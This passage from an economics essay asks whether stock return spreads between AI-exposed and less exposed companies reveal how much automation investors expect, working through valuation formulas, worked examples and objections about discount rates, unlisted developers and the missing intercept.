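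The formula also leaves out changes in sales. If investors expected exposed companies to lose 3% of their profits to new competitors, a 5% spread would imply savings worth 8%, and the 33% saving in the table would become 53%. If they expected AI to bring exposed companies more customers, the saving would be less than 33%. Finance experts in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* were unconvinced that an AI boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees, but their answers don't rule out smaller losses.

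Sales may have mattered in December 2022. The formula implies that less exposed companies also gain from AI, but by less. With the illustrative inputs, the savings would have raised the value of the average company by about 9%, yet the market fell during the two weeks, according to Eisfeldt and colleagues. Other bad news could have outweighed a 9% gain, but investors may instead have expected some companies to take business from others.

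Finally, the formula assumes that AI doesn't change discount rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that the prospect of an AI boom raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors require on shares by about three points. Faster profit growth would offset some of this. If ρ still rose from 4% to 6%, distant savings would be worth less today, and the table's 50% saving after ten years would have to be 61%.

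A change in the discount rate of only the exposed companies would distort the spread more directly. According to the summary by Borri and colleagues, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that companies investing more in AI develop higher market betas, meaning that their shares move more with the market. Investors usually require a higher return on such shares. If the exposed companies' discount rate rose by just 0.1 percentage points, from 7% to 7.1%, their shares would lose 2.4% of their value. To still produce a 5% spread, the savings would have to be worth 7.6% of the shares' original value, and the 33% saving in the table would become 51%.

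### Why one spread cannot separate speed from extent

Once θ and p are fixed, a spread determines only c × e^(−ρT), the saving discounted for delay. With a retained share of 25%, a 5% spread is consistent with a saving of 33% on exposed work today, 41% in five years or 74% in twenty. In the twenty-year case, AI eventually removes about 26% of all labour costs, more than twice as much as in the immediate case, but workers have two decades to adjust.

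The spread rules out some combinations, because AI can't save more than the whole cost of exposed work. If shareholders keep 25% of the savings and ρ is 4%, even a saving of 100% would have to arrive within about 27 years. The probability can't be too low either. If investors gave the scenario a 20% chance and expected shareholders to keep 25% of the savings, no possible saving would produce a 5% spread.

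These limits assume that Δx stays at 0.2, which it probably won't. The scores describe what AI could do in 2023, and Schubert warns that such estimates are almost immediately out of date because the models keep improving. If AI becomes able to do physical work or other work it can't do now, the exposed share will rise in both groups, and the gap between them may widen or narrow. If AI could do all work, Δx would be zero and the formula would give no spread, even if investors expected enormous savings.

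A second spread from a later event doesn't necessarily separate the size of the expected saving from its timing. Suppose investors expect a saving of 50% in ten years and then learn that it will arrive in five. With a retained share of 25%, Δx at 0.2 and W/Π at 3, the exposed shares should outperform the others by about 1.1%. They should outperform by the same amount if investors still expect the saving in ten years but raise their forecast of it from 50% to 61%.

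News that concerns only speed would avoid this ambiguity. Amodei's call for slower AI development in September 2026 came close, although investors could also have read it as news about risk or regulation. The formula suggests that if expected savings still accounted for a 5% difference in value between the two groups, a five-year delay would reduce that difference by only 0.9 percentage points. A portfolio of exposed and less exposed companies might easily move by that much for other reasons that morning.

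### Prices and forecasts with dates attached

Profit forecasts for particular years could separate the expected speed of automation from its expected extent. Investors who expect a small increase in profits now may pay the same price for a share as investors who expect a larger increase in ten years, but the two groups would disagree about profits three years from now. An analyst's forecast for that year would show which scenario the analyst expects.

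Eisfeldt and colleagues have already used analysts' forecasts to study AI exposure. Forecasts of earnings per share for the financial year ending in December 2023 rose slightly at exposed companies, which suggests that analysts expected some benefit almost immediately.

Moving from no exposed work to full exposure was associated with a 12.8-percentage-point increase in forecast long-term annual growth. A 0.2 gap in exposure between two groups therefore corresponds to about 2.6 points a year. If the faster growth lasted five years, the exposed companies' profits would end up about 13% higher than otherwise. A permanent 13% increase reached within five years should have raised their share prices by more than twice the 5% spread.

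The discrepancy may not mean much. The growth estimate has a t-statistic of 1.68, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero. It also compares monthly forecasts, so it can include news that arrived after the two-week window. Analysts may also have been more optimistic than the investors who set the price. Still, the comparison shows how to use dated forecasts to test a conversion. If investors had shared the analysts' central estimate, the 5% spread would have been too small.

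Profits are also evidence of speed. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that gross profitability rose more at exposed companies after ChatGPT's release, using quarterly accounts up to the third quarter of 2024. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have arrived within two years, although higher prices or sales can also raise gross profitability, as well as lower labour costs. Schubert found that exposed companies were also more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job advertisements by the end of 2024. Adoption was easier for companies that already had many workers with technical skills, which suggests that T varies between companies.

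Neither source covers the distant future. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts usually cover only about five years, so they can't show whether a large saving would arrive in fifteen years or thirty.

Prices of dividend contracts would provide a more direct measure, because traders back them with money. Exchanges offer contracts on the dividends paid in a particular year by the companies in some large stock indexes and by some individual companies. If news led traders to expect AI savings to begin in year seven, the prices of the exposed companies' dividends would rise for year seven onward and stay the same for earlier years. The first year with a higher price would indicate T, and the size of the increase would indicate θ × c, given p, Δx and W/Π. This method would require contracts on enough companies in both exposure groups, and such contracts rarely extend beyond ten years. Changes in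 discount rates could also affect the prices of later dividends more than those of earlier ones.

Long-dated options would mainly help estimate p. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $105 because investors are certain that AI will make the company 5% more valuable. If nothing else could change the share price, an option to buy it at $120 would be worthless. But if the share rose to $105 because investors saw a 10% chance that it would soon be worth $150 and a 90% chance that it would be worth $100, the option would be worth about $3. Comparing options with different purchase prices could therefore distinguish a small, certain saving from a large, unlikely one.

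Option expiry dates are of limited help in estimating T, because a share price jumps when investors learn that savings are coming, which may be years before the savings arrive. Options that expire in two years can show whether investors expect important news in that time, but shares in a company that will automate its work in 2040 could rise in 2027. Options on individual companies also usually expire within about three years.

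### A narrower conversion for software engineering

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI: Sizing the Software Engineering Channel* (2026), by Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, comes closest to the conversion described here. According to Borri and colleagues, it measures the productivity gains in software engineering that share prices imply, using how much companies' stock returns move with an index of AI shares.

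Concentrating on one occupation lets researchers compare the gain implied by a return spread with what AI has done for that occupation so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their work with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in the rest of the process.

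A forecast of automation therefore depends on which output one counts. If developers' hours did not change, 180% more commits would mean 64% less labour per commit, while 30% more releases would mean 23% less labour per release. Shareholders presumably care more about finished software than about commits, so 23% is the better guide to c. If investors had expected a 23% saving on all exposed work immediately after ChatGPT's release, the retained share would be 36% under the illustrative inputs. With a 64% saving, it would be 13%.

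## The case that modest spreads show no expectation of transformative AI

A restaurant chain or a staffing agency may pay several dollars in wages for every dollar of profit. If AI could do most of the work, and shareholders kept even part of the savings, profits would multiply. A company that already runs with few employees would gain much less. If investors expected most work to be automated, they should have bid up labour-heavy shares far more than labour-light ones. On this view, a spread of only a few percent shows that they don't expect it. The argument doesn't depend on investors guessing which AI developer will win, because the savings would arise at ordinary companies whose shares anyone can buy.

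No one seems to have published the argument in this form. The closest argument uses interest rates, from which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish infer that markets reject the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. But their appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, calls the attempt to extract such expectations from stock prices "simply futile". Halperin still objects to using stocks. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his complaint that they are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things".

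### How large the spread should be

The conversion formula can supply the number that the argument lacks. Sort companies by labour intensity, the ratio of wages to profits. Let the labour-heavy group pay $5 in wages for each dollar of profit and the labour-light group pay $1. AI can do all the work at both, it cuts the cost of that work by 80% in 15 years, and shareholders keep half of the saving. With ρ at 4%, the gap in returns is

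gap = p × θ × c × (5 − 1) × e^(−ρT) = p × 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 × e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.88 × p

If investors went from ignoring this scenario to being certain of it, labour-heavy shares would rise by 110% and labour-light shares by 22%, a gap of 88 percentage points. If they gave it a 10% chance, the gap would be about 9 points. A 5-point spread would be consistent with a probability of just under 6%.

Bank analysts have estimated large gains from milder assumptions. According to Benzinga, Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise earnings per share by 72% at the median company in a basket of 50 likely beneficiaries. Discounted over the same 15 years, that increase would add about 40% to today's share price.

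The wage ratios are more doubtful, since 5 is high for a large American company. Fortune (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI could be worth $920 billion a year to the companies in the S&P 500, or 41% of what they spend on pay, which puts their total pay at about $2.2 trillion. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* values the benefit at $13 trillion to $16 trillion, or 24% to 29% of the index's market value. The index was therefore worth about $55 trillion, and a year's pay was about 4% of that. In the formula, a company is worth 25 times its profit when ρ is 4%, so profit is also 4% of market value and W/Π is about 1.

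The average large company is thus about as labour-light as the benchmark's labour-light group. In a separate article, Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America attributed this to a long shift from labour-intensive manufacturing towards technology and health care. If the ratios were 2 and 0.5 instead of 5 and 1, certainty would produce a 33-point gap, and a 5% spread would allow a 15% probability.

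The benchmark also keeps the discount rate, ρ, fixed, whereas Chow and colleagues argue that transformative AI would raise interest rates, perhaps enough to lower share prices overall. In a 2023 model, Goldman Sachs found that faster productivity growth would add 9% to the fair value of the S&P 500, but that a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in interest rates would cancel the gain. If ρ rose from 4% to 8% in the benchmark scenario, the 88-point gap would shrink to 24 points, and a 5% spread would be consistent with a 21% probability of that scenario. Faster profit growth would offset part of this narrowing.

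### Reading timelines from chipmakers

Some people use share prices to infer when the market expects transformative AI to arrive. Chow and colleagues name Ajeya Cotra and Matthew Barnett, who have both written on AI timelines. In a comment on the appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, Barnett defended comparing semiconductor shares with shares in general. That is a return spread, but it compares sellers of AI equipment with everyone else instead of comparing employers.

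Barnett suggested comparing semiconductor shares with other shares because semiconductor companies are mostly public, private competitors would struggle to unseat them, and they have largely benefited when people expected demand for hardware to rise. The comparison also doesn't require knowing whether transformative AI would raise or lower the stock market as a whole. Nvidia had risen about 161% in the year or so since Barnett first suggested the measure, and Barnett predicted a similar rise in semiconductor shares if transformative AI was close.

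Spreads are not modest by this measure. The rise also reflects more than enthusiasm, since Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026, up 106% in a year, according to Roytburg. But chipmakers also profit from AI that is useful without being transformative. A chipmaker's shares might be worth $100 if AI disappoints, $200 if it becomes ordinary successful software and $300 if it transforms the economy. A price of $190 would then fit either a 90% chance of ordinary success with no chance of transformation, or a 45% chance of transformation with a 55% chance of disappointment. High chip prices therefore don't show whether investors expect transformation, although low prices would have been good evidence that they expected little from AI.

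A high price for AI shares may also overstate how likely investors think transformative AI is. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a future in which AI displaces their own consumption. If they value a dollar in that future five times as much as a dollar otherwise, they will pay for a 10% chance as though it were a 36% chance. This strengthens the argument from labour-heavy shares. If those shares would pay off when AI replaces workers, people who live on wages should also want them as insurance, and the benchmark gap should be larger than the formula predicts.

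The result also depends on the company chosen. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI. On the next trading day, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to fund purchases of shares such as CoreWeave's.

### If shareholders keep little

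The benchmark is most vulnerable to a low retained share. This table keeps everything else as before:

| Retained share | Gap if the scenario is certain | Gap at a 10% probability | Probability that a 5% spread allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 points | 9 points | 6% |
| 25% | 44 points | 4 points | 11% |
| 10% | 18 points | 2 points | 28% |
| 5% | 9 points | 0.9 points | 57% |

In the last row, investors could think the automation of most work more likely than not and still produce a spread of 5%. The spread limits only the product of the probability and the retained share, here to about 0.03. Chow and colleagues suggest that the retained share could be low because a state might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI and distribute the gains. Their example concerns AI developers, but a government could also tax what ordinary employers save through automation.

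Defenders can reply that investors don't have to buy the average labour-heavy company. Some have licences, locations, brands or data that competitors can't copy, and should keep much more than 5% of the savings from automation. Eisfeldt and colleagues found larger gains after ChatGPT's release at exposed companies with more data. If investors were confident of full automation, the shares of protected companies with large wage bills should have risen sharply, even if those of other labour-heavy companies hadn't. Researchers could test this by sorting stocks on both labour intensity and market power.

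Investors' reactions to actual cost-cutting give the defenders less support. Goldman Sachs analyzed recent layoff announcements and found that shares fell by an average of 2% even when companies gave benign reasons such as automation (Fortune, 2025). Layoffs often reveal weak sales, so the fall doesn't measure the retained share. Still, it is hard to reconcile with investors being eager to pay more for companies with smaller wage bills.

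### When labour-heavy shares fall behind

The benchmark predicts that labour-heavy shares will do better, but in early 2026 they did much worse. Goldman Sachs had named software and professional services as the industries with the most to gain from AI productivity, because they combine high labour costs with a high share of exposed work. By 25 February, a software stock fund had lost 21.3% since the start of the year, according to Benzinga's *Winners And Losers Of AI* (2026), while an oil-services fund had gained 34%. IBM, which has a high exposure score, fell 13% on 23 February. GMT8 Press' *Goldman Sachs team claims that asset-intensive stocks perform better* (2026) reports that capital-heavy companies have outperformed those that rely on labour or digital capital by about 35% since early 2025.

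These gaps are large and have the wrong sign. Savings on wages can't produce a negative gap in the formula, but lost sales can. If customers can use AI to do what they now pay a software company to do, the company's savings on wages won't make up for the lost sales. The Kent Clark Center described investors as worried that AI might over-deliver. Weighted by confidence, 61% of its finance experts were uncertain whether an AI boom would substantially reduce white-collar employers' valuations, 29% thought it would not and 10% thought it would. Because the sign is so uncertain, the lack of a large positive spread is weak evidence that investors expect little automation.

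A defender might answer that these price falls reflect fears about competition in a few industries over a few years, not an expectation of AI that does most human work. Much of the gap may also be unrelated to labour. Gold miners were among the biggest winners, and Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Meta were on track to spend $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2023 and 2026, spending that should directly help some capital-heavy suppliers.

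Goldman's screen also differed from the benchmark in comparing labour costs with revenue rather than profit. A software company with $40 of wages and $20 of profit per $100 of sales has a W/Π of 2, while a supermarket with $12 of wages and $3 of profit has a W/Π of 4. Goldman's measure ranks the software company as more labour-heavy, but the same percentage saving on wages would raise the supermarket's profit by twice as large a percentage.

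### Exposure to language models is a different ranking

The published spreads have a similar problem. They sort companies by exposure to current AI, which matters less if AI will eventually do everything. The exposed companies may also have smaller wage bills relative to their profits (W/Π). If W/Π was 2 in the exposed group and 4 in the other, the spread would have fallen by 44 points if investors had become certain of the benchmark scenario. The 5% that Eisfeldt and colleagues measured could therefore combine a larger gain from AI's help with office work and a loss from a slightly higher probability of full automation.

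The defenders' best answer is that even if AI will eventually do all work, it will probably do office work first. In an example where both groups have a W/Π of 3, the savings arrive in 10 years at the exposed companies and in 20 years at the others. If investors were certain of this, the benchmark's other values would give a spread of 27 points in favour of the exposed companies, so a 5% spread would allow a probability of about 19%. That is a weaker conclusion than 6%, and it requires the two groups to have similar wage ratios, but it doesn't require a new ranking of companies.

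Rankings based on share prices might seem to avoid the problem, since investors can take future automation into account. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far companies' share prices move with the use of AI agents, which carry out several steps of work using other software. It matches these estimates to 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. The gap was 4.73% after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, an agent for programming, and came from non-senior jobs. Companies whose shares do relatively well when agents spread therefore later hire less. This is consistent with the argument if shareholders keep some of the savings.

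Yet the published weekly spread of 0.604% is based on exposure to AI use of all kinds, which had no significant relationship with job advertisements once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents. Exposure to agents predicts hiring, but so far it has no reliable return spread to compare with the benchmark. In the earlier paper, Borri and colleagues found that companies more exposed to agents tended to earn higher returns, but the differences were small and statistically insignificant, which they attributed to agents being so new.

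### One revision among many

The ChatGPT spread also reflects only a change in investors' beliefs, so the benchmark's 6% is an upper limit only if they had no expectation of transformative AI beforehand. A reader of the appendix on stock prices raised the same problem about Nvidia, whose price can't be compared with what it would be if nobody expected AGI.

The defenders' argument is stronger here, because revisions to investors' expectations add up. Few people would say that investors in 2022 already expected AI to do most work. If the probability they assigned to this had since risen from 5% to 50%, labour-heavy shares should have outperformed by 37 points in total, whether the change came in one fortnight or over four years. Comparing fixed groups of shares over a long period would show this even if no single event did.

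Researchers could also check valuations, which doesn't require choosing an event. In the benchmark, with investors certain of the scenario, labour-heavy companies would trade at 52 times current profits and labour-light ones at 30 times. A difference of more than 70% would be hard to overlook, though researchers would still have to estimate what the ratios would be without AI, since labour-heavy companies may have slower growth or riskier profits for other reasons.

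### Beliefs that the spreads can rule out

The closest thing to a long comparison is a Goldman Sachs basket of companies that have high labour costs and mention AI when they discuss productivity. Oninvest's *Goldman* reported that the basket returned 16% from December 2023 to November 2025, 7 points less than the 23% return of the equal-weighted S&P 500.

Goldman picked the companies towards the end of the period, and two years of returns contain a lot of chance. Assuming the yearly difference between such a basket and the index has a standard deviation of about 8 points, the 95% range around −7 runs from roughly −29 to +15. If shareholders keep half the savings, a 15-point gain corresponds to a 17-point increase in the probability of the benchmark scenario. The basket's returns are therefore hard to reconcile with investors having become confident in those two years that AI would do most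 work by about 2040 and that employers' shareholders would keep half the savings. The returns don't rule out a 10-point increase in probability, which would have produced a gap of only 9 points.

With a retained share of 5%, the same data exclude nothing, because even complete certainty would have produced a gap of only 9 points.

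## The case that comparing stocks cannot reveal economy-wide expectations

If investors expect AI to make the whole economy much richer or poorer, a return spread may not reflect most of that expectation, because any effect that all companies share cancels out. On this view, a spread shows which companies investors expect to outperform but reveals little about how much automation they expect overall.

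### Two economies with the same spread

Suppose news about AI changes each company's share price according to a simple rule:

return = a + b × exposure

Here a is the effect that every company shares, whatever its exposure, and b is the extra return for each unit of exposure. Subtracting the less exposed group's return from the more exposed group's gives

spread = b × difference in exposure

and a has dropped out. With the exposure scores of 0.45 and 0.25 used earlier, a 5% spread implies that b is 0.25. It implies nothing about a:

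| | Common effect (a) | Return at exposure 0.45 | Return at exposure 0.25 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economy | 0% | 11.25% | 6.25% | 5 points |
| Second economy | 40% | 51.25% | 46.25% | 5 points |

Investors in the second economy have become far more optimistic about companies in general, but a long-short portfolio earns the same 5% in both economies. It would also earn 5% if a were −40% and every company in the table lost more than a quarter of its value.

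Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because comparing units at one time identifies the slope of a line (b) but not its intercept (a). *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, explains it with government spending. Suppose the government spends more in some regions than in others, output stays the same where it spends a lot, and output falls where it spends little. A comparison of regions would show that spending goes with higher output, although total output has fallen. The slides write a region's output as

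y = α + βx + γX + error

where x is spending in that region and X is average spending across all regions. One more dollar of spending everywhere changes output by β + γ. A comparison between regions finds only β, because X is the same for all of them.

The term γX is the effect on one region of spending in the others. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, give a simple model in which a dollar of government spending raises output by a dollar in the region that receives it, but by less than a dollar nationally. The spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces consumption in every region.

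AI could have similar effects on companies that use little of it. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) points out that workers who lose manufacturing jobs may push down wages in services, so the comparison group changes too. In the earlier example, profits rose by 6.75% at the insurer and 3.75% at the restaurant chain. Suppose some of the insurer's former staff look for restaurant work and restaurant wages fall by 4%. The chain saves another $12 million, its shareholders keep a quarter of that, and its profits also end up 6.75% higher. The spread disappears because automation at the insurer has affected the whole labour market.

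Other shared effects could be negative. If many office workers lost their incomes, restaurants and insurers would both lose customers, though both would gain customers if AI made most people richer.

A common effect as large as 40% would have been noticed in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the American market fell. If the market's volatility is about 20% a year, its return over eleven trading days has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Other bad news could easily have hidden a common gain of 5% or 8%, but hardly one of 40%. The objection is therefore weaker for those two weeks than the table suggests, although a hidden gain of 8% would still be larger than the measured spread. The objection is much stronger for a change in beliefs that took four years, because the market's return over four years has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, and a common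 effect of 40% could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

### When AI can do every job

The spread can also shrink as investors come to expect more automation, because every company's exposure would be 100% if AI could do all work.

Suppose there are two companies with equal wage bills. One spends 70% of its wages on office work and 30% on physical work, and the other spends 30% on office work and 70% on physical work. AI saves a third of the cost of any work it can do, shareholders keep a quarter of the saving, and each company pays $3 in wages for each dollar of profit. Investors had expected no automation, and now expect the savings to start at once:

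| What investors expect AI to do | Exposed share of wages | Rise in share prices | Spread | Saving on all labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of office work | 35% and 15% | 8.75% and 3.75% | 5 points | 8% |
| All office work | 70% and 30% | 17.5% and 7.5% | 10 points | 17% |
| All office work and half of physical work | 85% and 65% | 21.25% and 16.25% | 5 points | 25% |
| All work | 100% and 100% | 25% and 25% | 0 points | 33% |

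The spread is 5 points in two cases, although the saving on labour is three times as large in the second. If investors who already expected AI to do all office work learned that it would also do half of physical work, the office-heavy company's shares would rise by about 3% and the other company's by about 8%. The spread would then be about −5 points, even though the news was of more automation.

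This makes a small spread weaker evidence that investors expect little automation, although full automation would still produce a gap between the returns of labour-heavy and labour-light shares.

The history of computers is another reason to doubt that differences between companies would vanish. Chun et al. (2008), in *Creative destruction and firm specific performance heterogeneity*, found that more intensive use of information technology was associated with larger differences between companies in both stock returns and business performance. A technology that every company can use may still produce winners and losers. But those differences only affect a return spread if they are correlated with exposure. If half the highly exposed companies double in value and the other half go bankrupt, the group's average return is zero.

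### What extinction does to a spread

In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave four reasons why stock prices are a poor guide to when investors expect transformative AI, and they repeated them later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They were thinking mainly of the prices of AI developers and chipmakers, but each reason is also relevant to return spreads. The reason they considered most important is that AI might cause human extinction, which would make shares worthless.

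Suppose all shares start at $100. Investors come to see a 20% chance that AI will go well, which would make exposed shares worth $160 and others $140. They see a 70% chance that nothing changes and a 10% chance of extinction. Ignoring any reward for risk, exposed shares are now worth $102 and the others $98. The market as a whole hasn't moved, although investors think there is a 30% chance that AI will transform the world. If they instead saw an 80% chance that nothing changes and no chance of extinction, the prices would be $112 and $108, and the return spread would still be 4 percentage points.

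The objection weakens the case for using market-wide share prices more than the case for using spreads. The long-short portfolio still earns a return from the hopeful scenario, whereas the market index shows nothing. But the portfolio can't show whether investors also fear extinction.

Comparing stocks can reveal fear of a disaster that would hit some companies and spare others. Chow and colleagues cite Finer's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that shares of companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles fell further. Finer could use the less exposed companies as a comparison group, but extinction would leave no such group.

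### Profits that shareholders may not receive

The second reason is that companies may not keep the profits from transformative AI. They might be nationalised, as already mentioned. Chow and colleagues pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI had a cap on what its investors could earn, and that other developers might promise to donate profits above some threshold.

Once investors expect a company to reach its cap, a forecast of ten times as much profit does not raise its share price further. Readers of the appendix by Chow and colleagues tried to work out what this meant for Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. One reader took a rumoured limit of $105 billion on Microsoft's revenue from the deal, multiplied it by ten because Microsoft traded at about ten times its yearly revenue, and concluded that success would add about $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. Another replied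 that a multiple of ten applies only to revenue that recurs every year. If $105 billion is the total for all years, it could add at most about 6%, and less after discounting. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it confirmed the investment, which is within their normal daily movement, and investors had largely expected the news.

OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts Sam Altman's announcement in May 2025 that the company would move to ordinary stock. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful ones. OpenAI has since made the change and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft holds 27% of it, and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it holds 26%.

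Without the cap, more of any success at OpenAI should show up in Microsoft's share price. But removing it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will always put profit first. In September 2026, Sam Altman defended the nonprofit's role, arguing that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

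Ordinary employers have no such cap, although taxes and competition could shrink the spread between them in a similar way.

### Developers that the stock market leaves out

Chow and colleagues' third reason is that an unlisted company might build transformative AI. In 2023 the public could not trade shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so an investor who expected either company to transform the economy could not show it by buying that company's stock on an exchange.

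That has partly changed. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised about $81 billion, according to the Chinese financial commentator 宏观切片 (2026) in *Anthropic都成史上最大IPO了，OpenAI什么时候才上市啊？*. SpaceX, which Ma describes as Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had raised $85 billion in its listing earlier that year.

OpenAI is still private. It submitted preliminary paperwork to the SEC in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but Altman ruled out a listing that year. On 18 November, he repeated that OpenAI would list at some point but gave no date, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026).

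The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports that Altman told staff a listing was likely within a year, but that progress on AI that improves itself could delay it because there might be good reasons to be private at such a time. If OpenAI stayed private for that reason, it would be missing from the stock market in exactly the circumstances that people hope to forecast from share prices. Microsoft's stake would then be the main way for the public to trade on OpenAI's success.

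The published spreads all predate Anthropic's listing. This matters less for comparing employers than for valuing AI developers, because an insurer's shares can rise whether or not its AI supplier is listed. But if the insurer pays most of its savings to an unlisted supplier, the gain from automation doesn't appear in any share price.

The computer revolution may be a precedent for AI. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that an important invention first lowers the value of the stock market, because listed companies stick with old technologies while the inventors' companies are still private. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) describes a model in which new capital eventually destroys old capital, and old capital loses value as soon as investors expect this.

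Suppose listed companies are worth $100 in total. Investors learn of a technology that will destroy $30 of this value and create $80 of value in companies that aren't yet listed. Total wealth rises by half, to $150, but the stock market falls by 30%. If the companies most exposed to the technology lose 40% and the rest lose 20%, the spread is −20 points. Both the market and the spread would seem to show that investors expected the technology to reduce total wealth.

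*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000) describes roughly this happening in the 1970s. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers followed within two years. The American stock market's value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years. Microsoft did not list until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, but companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

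Hobijn and Jovanovic had to assume that investors foresaw the computer revolution by early 1973, that existing companies resisted it and that takeovers didn't quickly replace their managers. The first assumption is hard to accept in full because few people in 1973 had seen a personal computer. High inflation also hurt shares that decade. Jovanovic argues that the usual explanation, the jump in oil prices, fits worse. Higher oil prices should have reduced current profits more than distant ones, and shares in oil-intensive industries did not fall further than those in other industries.

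Part of the evidence for the computer explanation is a return spread. Shares in the industries that used information technology most intensively fell furthest in 1973 and 1974, and services did worse than many manufacturers. If Jovanovic is right, this negative spread showed which companies investors thought were vulnerable to the new technology, but anyone who took it as a forecast that computers would achieve little would have been badly wrong. The fall in software and professional services shares in early 2026 could be misread in the same way.

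### How faster growth changes the value of shares

The fourth reason is that faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits. It is not obvious which has the larger effect on share prices, and the two effects are easiest to compare in an economy without risk.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so interest rates must rise to persuade them. How far depends on their willingness to shift consumption over time, which economists call the intertemporal elasticity of substitution and write as ψ. If ψ is 0.5, a rise of 1 percentage point in the interest rate persuades people to plan for consumption growth that is half a point faster. Turning this round gives the interest rate that goes with a growth rate g:

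r = δ + g/ψ

where δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future even if they will be no richer. The 2023 post by Chow and colleagues uses the same rule with a δ of 1% and a ψ of 1. An increase in growth from 2% to 30% would then raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the Gordon formula says that the ratio of a share's price to its dividend is 1/(r − g). Replacing r with δ + g/ψ gives

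price/dividend = 1 / (δ + g/ψ − g) = 1 / (δ + (1/ψ − 1)g)

Everything depends on the sign of 1/ψ − 1. If ψ is below 1, faster growth raises the interest rate by more than it raises dividend growth, and shares fall. If ψ is above 1, shares rise. With δ at 3%:

| ψ | Interest rate when g is 2% | Price/dividend | Interest rate when g is 5% | Price/dividend | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
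| 0.5 | 7% | 20 | 13% | 12.5 | −37.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 33 | 8% | 33 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 43 | 6.3% | 75 | +75% |

The appendix by Chow and colleagues reverses the condition, saying that shares fall if ψ is greater than 1, and the later paper repeats the error. The paper's example fits the derivation, however. It cites an estimate of 0.1 for ψ, based on how people in Britain take out mortgages, and correctly says that share prices would then fall sharply on news of faster growth. The error doesn't change their broader point, because economists disagree about whether ψ is above or below 1. The paper notes that macroeconomists often use a value below 1 and asset-pricing specialists often use one above it.

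Chow and colleagues also estimated 1/ψ directly by comparing interest rates with professional forecasts of growth in many countries. Their estimates range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, which makes ψ about 1.9. With that value, in the riskless formula, an increase in growth from 2% to 5% would more than triple share prices, from 48 to 154 times dividends. Taken literally, the evidence they offer for their interest-rate argument implies that expectations of rapid growth would raise the stock market, so a large common effect would at least have a predictable sign.

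But they rightly don't put much weight on any particular value. Forecasts of growth are imperfect measures of what investors believe, and this measurement error usually pushes such estimates of 1/ψ towards zero, which makes ψ look too high. The very low mortgage-based estimate also conflicts with share prices. If ψ were 0.1 and growth were 2%, shares would trade at less than 5 times their dividends, far below their actual price.

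The formula can't describe explosive growth if ψ is above 1. With ψ at 1.5 and growth of 30% forever, dividends grow at a rate above the interest rate, and the formula gives an infinite share price. Any sensible forecast has to let growth slow eventually. Dividends might also grow faster or more slowly than the economy, depending on who gets the income from automation.

Even the moderate case in the table, an increase in growth to 5%, could change all share prices by anything from −37.5% to +75%. This change would all be part of the common effect, *a*, so comparing companies with the same timing of profits would not reveal any of it.

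### Whether relative prices solve the problem

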